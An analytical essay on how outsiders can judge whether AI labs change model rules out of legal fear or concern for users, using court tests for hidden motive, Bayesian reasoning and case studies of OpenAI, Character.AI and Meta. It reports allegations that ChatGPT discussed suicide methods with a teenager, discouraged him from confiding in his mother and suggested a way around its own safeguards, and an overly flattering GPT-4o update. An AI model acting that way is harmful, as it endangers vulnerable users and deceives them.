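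Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median score of 6 or 7 is a pass. OpenAI collected 20 answers to each prompt, according to the instructions in its *model spec evals*.

GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe believe the models have improved, but accept that part of the gap arises because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. They also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test gives breaking a haiku rule the same weight as giving a dangerous answer.

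The model with the highest score also did the grading, so it may have favoured its own answers, although researchers checked the compliance notes against human judgments. The test averages fewer than three prompts for each point in the Spec, which is enough to compare models broadly but not to find out whether a revised rule on children's doses changed anything. Because the test measures compliance with the Spec, it can't show whether customers obey the usage policy.

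Even so, outsiders can run the test on each new model and look for sudden changes in the results for one section of the Spec. To study a particular rule, they would need to write many more prompts, preferably keeping some private so that a lab could not train its models on them.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that without better evidence, a lab could respond to public pressure by changing its spec but not its model. He also points out that evaluations can miss failures that occur in extremely long chats, and OpenAI's test conversations are short. Chan wants labs to report regularly on how well their models follow the rules after release. These reports would draw on conversations that outsiders can't see.

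## Can outsiders infer the motive from timing, scope and comparison?

A before-and-after test can show that a model started refusing questions about doses in June, but not why the lab wanted it to refuse. Judges face a similar problem when someone gives a respectable reason for a decision but may have had a worse one. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court developed three tests for hidden motives, and outsiders can adapt them to a lab's policy change. The motive matters less for a lab than in a racial discrimination case, because racial discrimination is usually illegal and trying to avoid lawsuits isn't. But if a lab changed a rule on its lawyers' advice, readers have more reason to check its safety claims.

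### How courts look for a hidden motive

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), a nonprofit developer asked a Chicago suburb to rezone 15 acres for 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes. The homes would probably have been racially integrated, in a village where 27 of the 64,000 residents were black. The village refused. To win its constitutional claim, the developer had to show that racial discrimination was a motivating factor in the refusal, but didn't have to show that it was the only factor or the main one.

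The Court listed the kinds of evidence that could reveal such a motive. Most of them have a counterpart at a lab.

| Evidence | What the Court found in the village | What to look for at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the people eligible for the homes | Whether the people who lose answers are the ones the lab says it is protecting |
| Background | The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 | What led the lab to change similar rules in the past |
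| Sequence of events | Little that would arouse suspicion | What happened just before the change |
| Procedure | The village followed its usual steps, though it never asked its own planner for an opinion | Whether the lab skipped its usual tests or reviews |
| Substance | The village applied criteria it had used before | Whether the lab ignored evidence it normally relies on, such as error rates |
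| Record | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning | Drafts, emails and test reports from the time |

The village won because little besides the effect of its decision suggested a racial motive. The Court said it would have been a "far different case" if the village had always zoned the land for apartments and then switched to houses when it learned of the plan.

A lab that answers questions about doses for years, then bans them a week after a family sues, looks rather like that imaginary village. But the lab may have learned from the lawsuit that its model gives dangerous answers, while the village would have learned nothing from the developer's plan about whether the land suited apartments.

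*McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) concerns how to test a stated reason. Green, a black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft maker and joined a protest that used cars to block the roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, he applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest.

The U.S. Supreme Court restated the procedure in a later case. The worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination, for instance that he was qualified and the company kept looking for someone else. The company must then give a legitimate reason. Finally, the worker can try to prove that the reason is a pretext. The Court thought evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant.

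An outsider can follow the same steps, starting by showing that a rule reduced the lab's legal exposure and that the lab used to allow the answers it now forbids. If the lab replies that one dangerous error in 200 answers is too many, the outsider can look for another subject, such as home wiring, where the lab's model makes equally dangerous errors just as often. If the model still answers questions about wiring, and nobody has sued over wiring, the stated reason doesn't fully explain the rule on doses. The lab may not have tested its answers about wiring yet, so it deserves a chance to explain.

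Disproving a lab's stated reason would not prove that liability was the real one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge found that an employer's stated reasons for demoting a black supervisor were not the real reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this finding did not automatically win him the case, because the employer could have been hiding something other than racism, such as a personal grudge. A lab might likewise be hiding a wish to save money or avoid bad press.

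A company can also have two real reasons for a policy change. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher, citing both his call to a radio station about a new staff dress code and his obscene gestures at two students. The First Amendment protected the call but not the gestures.

The Court held that Doyle had to show that the call was a motivating factor. The board could then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. The Court reasoned that without this defense, a teacher with a poor record could make his job safer by calling a radio station.

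The definition of a liability-driven change uses much the same test. A lawsuit can make managers more confident about a rule, but the change isn't liability-driven if they would have adopted the same rule anyway. In court, the board had to prove that it would have acted the same way, which is sensible because it held the records. Outsiders can't force a lab to prove anything, but they can ask whether it has a draft dated before the lawsuit.

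### Why timing is weak evidence

When a user dies after taking a chatbot's advice, the company learns about a danger and becomes exposed to a lawsuit at the same time. It would probably change the chatbot's rules soon afterwards whether it cared only about its users or only about its legal bills, so the date of the change is weak evidence of the motive.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how little. Suppose someone is deciding whether a change was liability-driven:

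New odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if the change was liability-driven ÷ probability of the fact if it was not)

Suppose a liability-driven change has a 60% chance of coming within a month of a death, and any other change has a 50% chance. The ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. If a change does come within a month of a death, someone who began at even odds that liability drove it should move to odds of 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 55%, only slightly higher than the original 50%.

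Suppose the lab stopped giving dose answers only in states whose courts had allowed lawsuits over them. This might happen in 25% of liability-driven changes but only 5% of others, since a wrong dose is dangerous in every state. The pattern is then five times as likely if liability drove the change, so someone who started at even odds should raise their probability of that motive to about 83%. Someone who started at 20% would reach only about 56%, so two people can reasonably disagree even when they accept the same evidence.

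Outsiders can easily count the same evidence several times. A change might follow a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation, a senator's letter, a public protest and a fall in the company's popularity. If these facts were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise the probability from 50% to 71%. But all five could result from a single death, in which case the other four add little to the first.

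Timing is more informative when the company learns of the danger well before it faces a lawsuit. If a lab's pharmacists reported dosing errors in January and the lab changed its policy only after a family sued in June, the lawsuit explains the change better than the errors do. The inference isn't certain, because the lawsuit may have led senior managers to read the pharmacists' report. A change made before any lawsuit may also be motivated by liability, since companies can see lawsuits coming.

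### Comparisons that separate harm from exposure

A good comparison keeps the danger the same and varies the legal exposure. Frakes and Gruber did this by comparing patients in military hospitals who could sue with those who could not. Outsiders can look for similar differences in legal exposure among a chatbot's users.

A tester could compare a model's answers in different countries. New Zealand compensates people for accidental injuries through a public scheme and bars most lawsuits for damages over them. If a model refused to state the dose of a medicine in Los Angeles but stated it in Auckland, legal exposure would be a likely explanation. The tester would first have to check that both countries sell the medicine in the same strength. If the model refused in both places, the tester would learn little, because running one version everywhere is cheaper for the lab whatever its motive for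 the refusal.

Responsibility also varies by contract. A hospital that buys access to a model may accept responsibility for how its staff use it, while the lab deals with consumers directly. But the danger also differs, because a nurse can catch a wrong dose that a parent would miss. A pharmacy chain that passes the model's answers straight to its customers would be a fairer comparison with the lab's own app.

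A law that protects people under 18 allows another comparison, because someone a month short of 18 is about as vulnerable as someone a month past it. Suppose that after such a law takes effect, refusals rise by 30 percentage points for 17-year-old users and by 5 points for 18-year-olds, a difference of 25 points. But a lab that wanted to protect teenagers would also need an age cutoff, and might well choose 18 without any law. If the difference is only 5 points in states without such a law, the law probably accounts for the other 20 points.

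The opposite design keeps legal exposure constant and varies the harm. Florida's maximum penalty for a deceptive claim is the same whether a company has misdescribed its privacy settings or its handling of overdoses. If a lab were accused of both and fixed the overdose problem first, concern for users would be a natural explanation. But a judge would probably impose a larger penalty for the overdose claim, so the exposure isn't quite equal.

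With enough test questions, an outsider could make both comparisons at once. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | Low legal exposure | High legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm | 5% | 35% |
| High harm | 15% | 45% |

Higher legal exposure raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points whether the harm is low or high, while greater harm raises it by only 10. This lab's refusals seem to depend more on the risk of a lawsuit than on the danger to users. The table is hard to fill because dangerous answers are usually also the ones that get companies sued.

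### Copyright and OpenAI's Sora app

In copyright, a company can face high legal exposure over outputs that do little harm. A video of a cartoon character seldom endangers the person who asks for it, but an American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes.

OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, and users soon filled it with other companies' characters. Studios that objected had to opt out. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on his blog that rights holders would get more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule that already applied to real people's likenesses. He said many of them were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, or whether they could use them at all. The head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, publicly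 demanded action three days later.

Altman did not present the new limits on Sora as a safety measure. OpenAI acted within days, and the limits depended on who owned a character rather than on whether a video might harm anyone. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. A licence does not make a video of Mickey Mouse any safer, so the restriction must have been about permission.

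Outsiders can compare a lab's safety rules with its copyright rules, which are an imperfect measure of legal caution. A rule on doses that applied only where the lab faced a legal threat, and was dropped once the threat had gone, would look a lot like a copyright rule. How quickly a lab acts is a poorer guide to its motive, because a lab that cared about its users would also hurry after a death, and blocking a named character is easier than recognising a dangerous conversation. Copyright rules are an imperfect measure because labs can have commercial reasons for them too. OpenAI wanted the studios as business partners, and would have had reason to please them even if they could not sue.

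### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company that October, and other families sued later. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It said that journalists and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in these chats and how the chats might affect them even when its content controls worked perfectly.

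The timing fits several explanations. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and about two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed the state's companion chatbot law. The company probably didn't write its policy overnight in response to the bill, but it could have known the bill was coming. It may also have learned from a year of lawsuits that its earlier, milder protections weren't enough.

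The scope of the ban is more informative, though it doesn't settle the question. California's law did not require a ban, so Character.AI could have complied and kept its teenage users. It went much further, perhaps because it was worried about them, or because it wanted no more lawsuits from their parents. Adults kept open-ended chat, although some lonely adults may be just as vulnerable. But most people, including courts and legislators, think children deserve extra protection, so a line at 18 fits both motives.

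Legal exposure was probably a motivating factor, since the company mentioned regulators. It is much harder to tell from the public facts whether the company would have introduced the ban without that exposure, which was the question in *Mt. Healthy*.

### OpenAI's rules on reporting users to the police

The history of OpenAI's police-reporting rule is easier to follow because the company described the rule publicly before and after a mass shooting. In February 2026, according to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The attacker opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered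 only after the shooting.

Some employees had urged OpenAI to alert the Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The company decided that the messages did not show the "credible and imminent planning" that its rule required.

Two months after closing the account, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may" report users if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

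If O'Leary's dating is right, the shooting and the lawsuits over it did not cause the change. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for when the change happened, and the company had a legal reason to show that it was already improving. A dated copy of the revised criteria would be much better evidence. O'Leary also did not say whether, after relaxing the rule, OpenAI rechecked the accounts it had already closed. Rechecking them might have uncovered this account, though it would have taken time and meant reading more private conversations.

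O'Leary's letter also contained new promises, and legal exposure explains some of these better. Two days earlier, OpenAI had met Canadian ministers, who left disappointed. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the justice minister had threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach. O'Leary then promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, and wrote that the ministers had requested them. Shootings are just as terrible in other countries, so a promise made only to Canada suggests that pressure from its government mattered. However, OpenAI may already have had such contacts elsewhere, and they could save lives whatever the company's motive.

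By April, OpenAI had included the looser criteria in a general statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), that did not single out Canada. The post also replaced "may refer" with a plain statement that the company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the post did not mention Tumbler Ridge, although Altman had apologised to the town a few days before. Seven victims' families sued that month. Someone who read only the post would not learn that OpenAI had changed its rule or that the old rule had failed.

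Legal exposure can also be a reason to report less. A mistaken report can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and that person might sue too. OpenAI has consistently cited privacy as a reason for restraint, which is a good reason even if restraint also saves the company work.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the changes in February and April, but OpenAI already had reason to expect lawsuits when it made them. Before filing, the B.C. government (2026) announced that it was hiring two law firms to explore ways to hold the company accountable.

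OpenAI announced further limits at the end of October. Teenagers would no longer get practical details about weapons even if they showed no sign of violent intent, and ChatGPT could end conversations that fixated on violence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, notes that some of the limits apply to users of all ages.

The attacker in Tumbler Ridge was 18, so a rule for younger teenagers would not have applied at the time of the shooting. The rule matches the complaints of the eight states that had sued two weeks earlier, largely over harm to children. This makes the liability explanation slightly more likely for the teenage rule, but the limits for all ages support the safety explanation.

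Outsiders can't yet tell what OpenAI's looser criteria have achieved. The company reported more than 200 users to the police between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Even with an earlier figure, readers would need to know how many of the reported users were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from 2027, which could include both figures.

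### What internal records show, and which ones get out

Internal records can reveal a motive that outsiders would otherwise have to guess. They did so when the Supreme Court examined the census question. The best-known example involving chatbots is a Meta document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported in August 2025. It set out what Meta's chatbots could say and treated "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta said it had removed them after Reuters asked.

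According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so legal review doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more cautious. Lawyers may approve a rule because they think the company can defend it, or because they haven't read all 200 pages carefully.

The timing of Meta's correction is also better evidence of motive than timing usually is. Meta had written the passages itself, so it can't have learned much about what they allowed from a journalist's questions. Unless senior managers had never seen the passages, the prospect of publicity is the most plausible reason for the sudden change. This still doesn't prove that Meta was worried about liability, because it could have feared angry parents and advertisers more than courts.

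Outsiders know about the employees' debate in the Tumbler Ridge case because the Wall Street Journal reported it, as The Logic notes. Thirty people who were present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed lawsuits on 2 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. If so, the company put its image ahead of its own experts' judgment.

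OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had been involved. He also denied that public relations played any part. One of the complaints alleges Lehane's involvement only on information and belief, so the plaintiffs still have to prove it. The emails from June 2025 could show who is right, but the public hasn't seen them. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has also refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

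Former employees can explain how a company usually works, but they may not know about the decision in question. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. His experience makes him worth listening to on the general problem, but the team reviewed the attacker's account in 2025, the year after he worked there. He now helps run a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI.

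The records that reach the public are also a biased sample. An employee is more likely to leak a memo about an ignored warning than one about a routine decision that went well, and a journalist is more likely to publish it. Suppose a lab makes 100 policy decisions, and managers overrule the safety staff in 10 of them. If 20% of those 10 decisions leak and 1% of the other 90 do, an average of 2 from the first group and 0.9 from the second will become public. Managers would have overruled safety staff in about 70% of the leaked decisions but only 10% of all decisions.

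Lawsuits produce a similar bias, because plaintiffs quote the passages that help them. The bias matters less to someone who is studying one decision and can read the whole exchange. A complete set of emails about a dose rule would be strong evidence of why the lab adopted that rule, even if the leak was unusual.

Attorney-client privilege covers a lawyer's memo recommending a change but not usually a safety researcher's warning. Public records therefore probably overstate how often managers ignore safety staff and understate how often they change a rule on a lawyer's advice.

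## A case examined in full: OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has rewritten its rules on suicide and self-harm several times since 2022, and most versions are public. The family of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, has accused the company in court of weakening the rules to keep users talking. The order of events seems to support the family, because the rules became looser before the lawsuit and stricter after it. The wording of the rules supports the family less well, because the version in force when Raine died already forbade much of what his parents say ChatGPT did.

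### The Raines' lawsuit and OpenAI's defence

Adam Raine, a teenager from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm and that no one intervened.

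On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards. The company said it trains ChatGPT to respond to someone who wants to hurt themselves by acknowledging their feelings and steering them towards help, and that it automatically blocks answers its classifiers identify as breaking that training. It also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations like Adam's.

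The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October. In *Amended Complaint* (2025), a news alert about the filing, the family's side says OpenAI "twice dismantled suicide prevention safeguards" before Adam's death, both times to increase engagement. That would be intentional misconduct, a more serious charge than the reckless indifference the Raines had alleged before. The alert is advocacy, so its quotations need checking.

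In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. It also said he had broken its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid bypassing its safeguards. The family says ChatGPT had suggested a way around the safeguards. Several lawyers who read OpenAI's usage policy as an attempt to make users responsible had expected the company to use its terms in roughly this way.

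OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check the figure of 100. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't contradict the family's main allegation, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and discuss methods in the next.

### The rules at each date

| Date | Rule | OpenAI's public explanation | What else was happening |
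|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Decline requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm according to the family | Published in 2023 to show how OpenAI guided the people who trained ChatGPT | ChatGPT launched that November |
| 8 May 2024 | Do not change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm (both as the family quotes them) | To let the public discuss how models should behave | GPT-4o launched five days later |
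| 12 February 2025 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm; never change or quit the conversation | Customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom | Adam was already discussing suicide with ChatGPT |
| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm rule also covers delusions and mania; new rule on real-world ties | To support people's well-being | Two months after the lawsuit, five days after the amended complaint |
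| 18 December 2025 | Separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers have different developmental needs | Two weeks before California's companion chatbot law took effect |
| 18 August 2026 | No romantic language with teenagers, encouragement of dependence, or hints that the model has feelings | To protect teenagers' real-world relationships | Eleven weeks after Florida sued |

The 2022 rule may have been narrower than the family suggests. The family quotes the guidelines as telling the model to "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" and says this applied to self-harm conversations "outright". But Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines told ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content, such as text that promotes hatred or glorifies violence. Someone who says they want to die hasn't asked for any content, so the rule may not have covered them. OpenAI's August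 2025 post also says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, it gave up plain refusals more than a year before the first Model Spec.

The date of that first Spec is therefore a poor guide to when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the document drew partly on documentation the company already used. The instruction to stay in the conversation could have been new in May 2024 or an older one that OpenAI was publishing for the first time.

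OpenAI also released a version dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam died. It can't have been a response to his death, which is a good reason not to infer much from matching dates.

### Checking the family's account of February 2025

The family says that in February 2025 OpenAI "downgraded" its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care in risky situations and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". On this reading, ChatGPT could help someone plan a suicide that was not imminent.

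Under the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February, the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This is a hard rule, at what was then the highest level of authority. It appears in a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". A separate rule covers imminent harm, with examples such as a gas leak and unstable scaffolding. The self-harm rule uses the word "imminent" only to specify when the model should tell someone to get help immediately.

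The family also says that staying in the conversation was the primary instruction and avoiding encouragement the secondary one. The February text ranks them the other way. Its instruction never to "change or quit the conversation" is only a default, so the ban on enabling self-harm outranks it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for ways to die by suicide, and the model is supposed to decline, express concern, suggest a crisis line and offer to keep listening.

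The family is right that self-harm was missing from the Spec's list of disallowed content, which included copyrighted material and targeted political manipulation. For some items on the list, such as detailed instructions for dangerous activities, the Spec allows no exceptions for context. The self-harm section has no similar sentence, so a model trained on the Spec might comply more readily with a user who claimed a harmless purpose. But the ban on dangerous instructions covers activities that "could harm people", and suicide methods seem to fall under it.

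The family has a better argument, which holds even without a downgrade. OpenAI told its model never to leave a conversation about suicide, and its safeguards became less reliable as conversations grew longer. The instruction might be sensible alone, but combined with those safeguards it kept vulnerable people talking to the model when it was most likely to fail. On this argument, OpenAI was careless about the combination, even if nobody there traded safety for engagement.

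As evidence of the February revision's effect, *Amended Complaint* gives figures for Adam's use of ChatGPT:

| Month (2025) | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

These figures are alarming, but they can't show that the revision caused the rise. A teenager who was becoming more distressed would probably have talked to ChatGPT more, and more about self-harm, under any version of the rules. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o itself in late January and late March. A fairer test would compare many users before and after 12 February, but only OpenAI has the data for it. The figures also imply about 50 chats a day with self-harm language in April, or more than 500 that month before he died. The first complaint said OpenAI had flagged 377 messages in total, so the two counts presumably use different definitions.

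Finally, the family said in October that the guidelines in force when Adam died "remain unchanged today". OpenAI had revised the Spec in September, and it revised the self-harm section five days after the family's statement. But the October version kept the instruction the family objected to most, which told the model never to change or quit a conversation about mental health.

### Does refusing protect people in crisis?

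OpenAI may have kept that instruction because abandoning a suicidal person can itself do harm. Suicide-prevention research gives this explanation some support.

Asking someone about suicide doesn't seem to put the idea in their head, though people used to worry that it might. Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, published in 2005. Two days after taking a survey that asked about suicide, students were no more distressed or suicidal than those who had taken a survey without those questions. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked seemed slightly better off. In 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, none of which had found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked.

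A good listener can also help. In a trial published in 2013, Gould and colleagues randomly varied when 17 American crisis centres trained their counsellors in a method that explores a caller's reasons for living as well as for dying. Researchers listened to 1,507 calls and judged that callers were less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end if their counsellor had been trained. Even minimal contact may help. In 2001 Motto and Bostrom reported on 843 patients who had turned down further treatment after leaving hospital. Those who received occasional short letters of concern had a lower suicide rate for the first two years, although later trials of similar messages had mixed results.

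None of this justifies discussing methods. A 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by 13% after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Withholding methods while continuing to listen, as the Spec directs, therefore fits the research quite well, and better than replying only "I can't answer that."

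But a chatbot that talks to a teenager for hours every day isn't much like a survey, a letter or a crisis counsellor. A counsellor tries to connect the caller with other help, can often send an ambulance, and eventually ends the call. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. There is better evidence for staying with someone until they reach other help than for staying indefinitely.

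OpenAI cited none of this research when it announced the first two versions of the Spec. If it cited the research now, that would be an after-the-fact reason, though the studies would still be evidence about whether the rule is good.

### What OpenAI admitted it was changing

OpenAI did not mention self-harm in its announcement of the May 2024 Spec. If the company had until recently told its models to refuse conversations about it, it should have admitted the reversal. If it had dropped refusals in early 2023, it had less to admit in 2024 but should have told the public earlier.

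In its February 2025 announcement, OpenAI emphasised intellectual freedom and giving users more control, and again didn't mention self-harm. This omission seems less serious because the ban stayed in place, but a parent who wanted to know how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal teenager would have had to read the Spec.

OpenAI was more open about the stricter rules. In its October 2025 release notes, it announced that the self-harm section now covered delusions and mania, and described the new rule on real-world ties, which bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human company. It also described the under-18 principles clearly in the December notes. Zhu found a similar pattern in safety frameworks, where companies announced strengthened commitments more clearly than weakened ones.

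Between February and October 2025, OpenAI added an instruction for the model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a danger to someone's life, even if they never mention suicide. In OpenAI's example, a user who has just lost a job asks where to buy something that could be used for self-harm. This may be the most useful addition to the rule, since people in danger often don't say so directly, but OpenAI didn't mention it in either the September or the October notes. A company that wanted only to look good in court would be unlikely to leave it out of the notes, so the omission seems more likely to have been careless.

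The August 2026 notes described another change, to the rules on relationships with teenagers, as "additional clarity", which understated it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explained that the new rules went beyond blocking romantic or sexual roleplay. ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

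Press coverage can mislead in the other direction. Taken literally, the headline of Ortutay's (2026) article on the same launch, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, means that ChatGPT has gone back to refusing to discuss suicide. But under OpenAI's principles for teenagers, the model should urge a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line, which it could hardly do without talking about suicide.

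### Whether the evidence fits the rules

OpenAI gave no evidence about self-harm for the 2024 and February 2025 versions. In the February announcement, it mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, but it didn't say whether any of them considered suicide.

OpenAI published much more to support the October 2025 version. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, released the same day, estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap. These figures are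 a reasonable basis for extending the rule beyond suicide, although they can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse.

*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes OpenAI's under-18 principles as based on developmental science and reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. It quotes the association's chief executive, but the quotation is a general call for developers to protect young users and doesn't assess the principles. The post also doesn't identify which of the association's suggestions OpenAI adopted.

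The principles closely match the Raines' allegations. Under them, the model should involve parents and other trusted adults when a teenager is at risk, and refuse to help hide harmful behaviour. The Raines say ChatGPT discouraged Adam from talking to his mother. OpenAI would have had good reason to write the same principles whether it was learning from the case or preparing for the next lawsuit.

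If ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, as the Raines allege, it broke the February 2025 Spec, and rewriting the Spec would not have stopped it. The problem would be that the model didn't follow the rules, so OpenAI's changes to its models and product matter more than its changes to the text. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. On 3 October, more than three weeks before it published the new rules, it updated GPT-5, by then its main model, to recognise distress better.

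### What the dates can show

OpenAI loosened its rules before the lawsuit and tightened them after it. Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the loosening well, because a company mainly worried about being sued would probably have kept refusing. OpenAI may have loosened the rules to keep users longer or because it thought suicidal people needed a response, and the dates fit both explanations.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o in late April, although staff who tested its tone thought it too flattering. According to the report, users in a trial were more likely to return to the updated model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The report supports the claim that engagement influenced OpenAI's decisions about its models. But the update concerned the model's personality and came out after Adam's death, so this episode can't show why OpenAI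 wrote the self-harm rule.

The stricter rules could reflect fear of lawsuits, lessons from Adam's death, or both, and timing alone can't show which. Still, OpenAI had evidence by March 2025, from its trial with MIT, that heavy use was associated with emotional dependence, and it added the rule on real-world ties only in October, after the Raines had sued. That delay makes outside pressure a somewhat more likely explanation. But the trial found only correlations, and seven months isn't very long for a company to agree on a new hard rule.

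The guidance on delusions suggests the opposite. The Raines' lawsuit was about suicide, and OpenAI published the guidance ten days before seven more lawsuits were filed on 6 November, some by people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. The company could still have anticipated those lawsuits, because newspapers had been reporting such cases for months.

By the time of the 2026 revision, OpenAI was under legal pressure. Florida had sued it in June, and the states' trial against Meta over harm to children began the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The launch included study tools and new parental controls that must have taken months to prepare, so the trial can't have prompted it, but the wider legal threat may well have.

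### How OpenAI treated other risks

According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines say OpenAI uses technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, the company protected itself from publishers' claims more firmly than it protected users from a danger to their lives.

Part of this difference could be justified. Someone who can't get the lyrics of a song loses very little, while someone in crisis might take a sudden end to the conversation as a rejection. That risk would justify keeping the conversation open, but not letting through answers about methods, which OpenAI says its classifiers should block.

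In the August 2025 post that described its rule for reporting threats against others to the police, OpenAI said it was not reporting users at risk of suicide, to respect their privacy. Many adults would prefer that, since a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis. The case for privacy is weaker for a 16-year-old, and the next month OpenAI began notifying some parents. It now sends these alerts in limited high-risk situations when a parent has linked their account to their child's. OpenAI appears to have corrected a real mistake. The change is harder to attribute to liability alone, because promising alerts exposes OpenAI to a new legal claim whenever one fails. Oregon has already accused it of failing to alert parents.

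### Did ChatGPT's answers improve?

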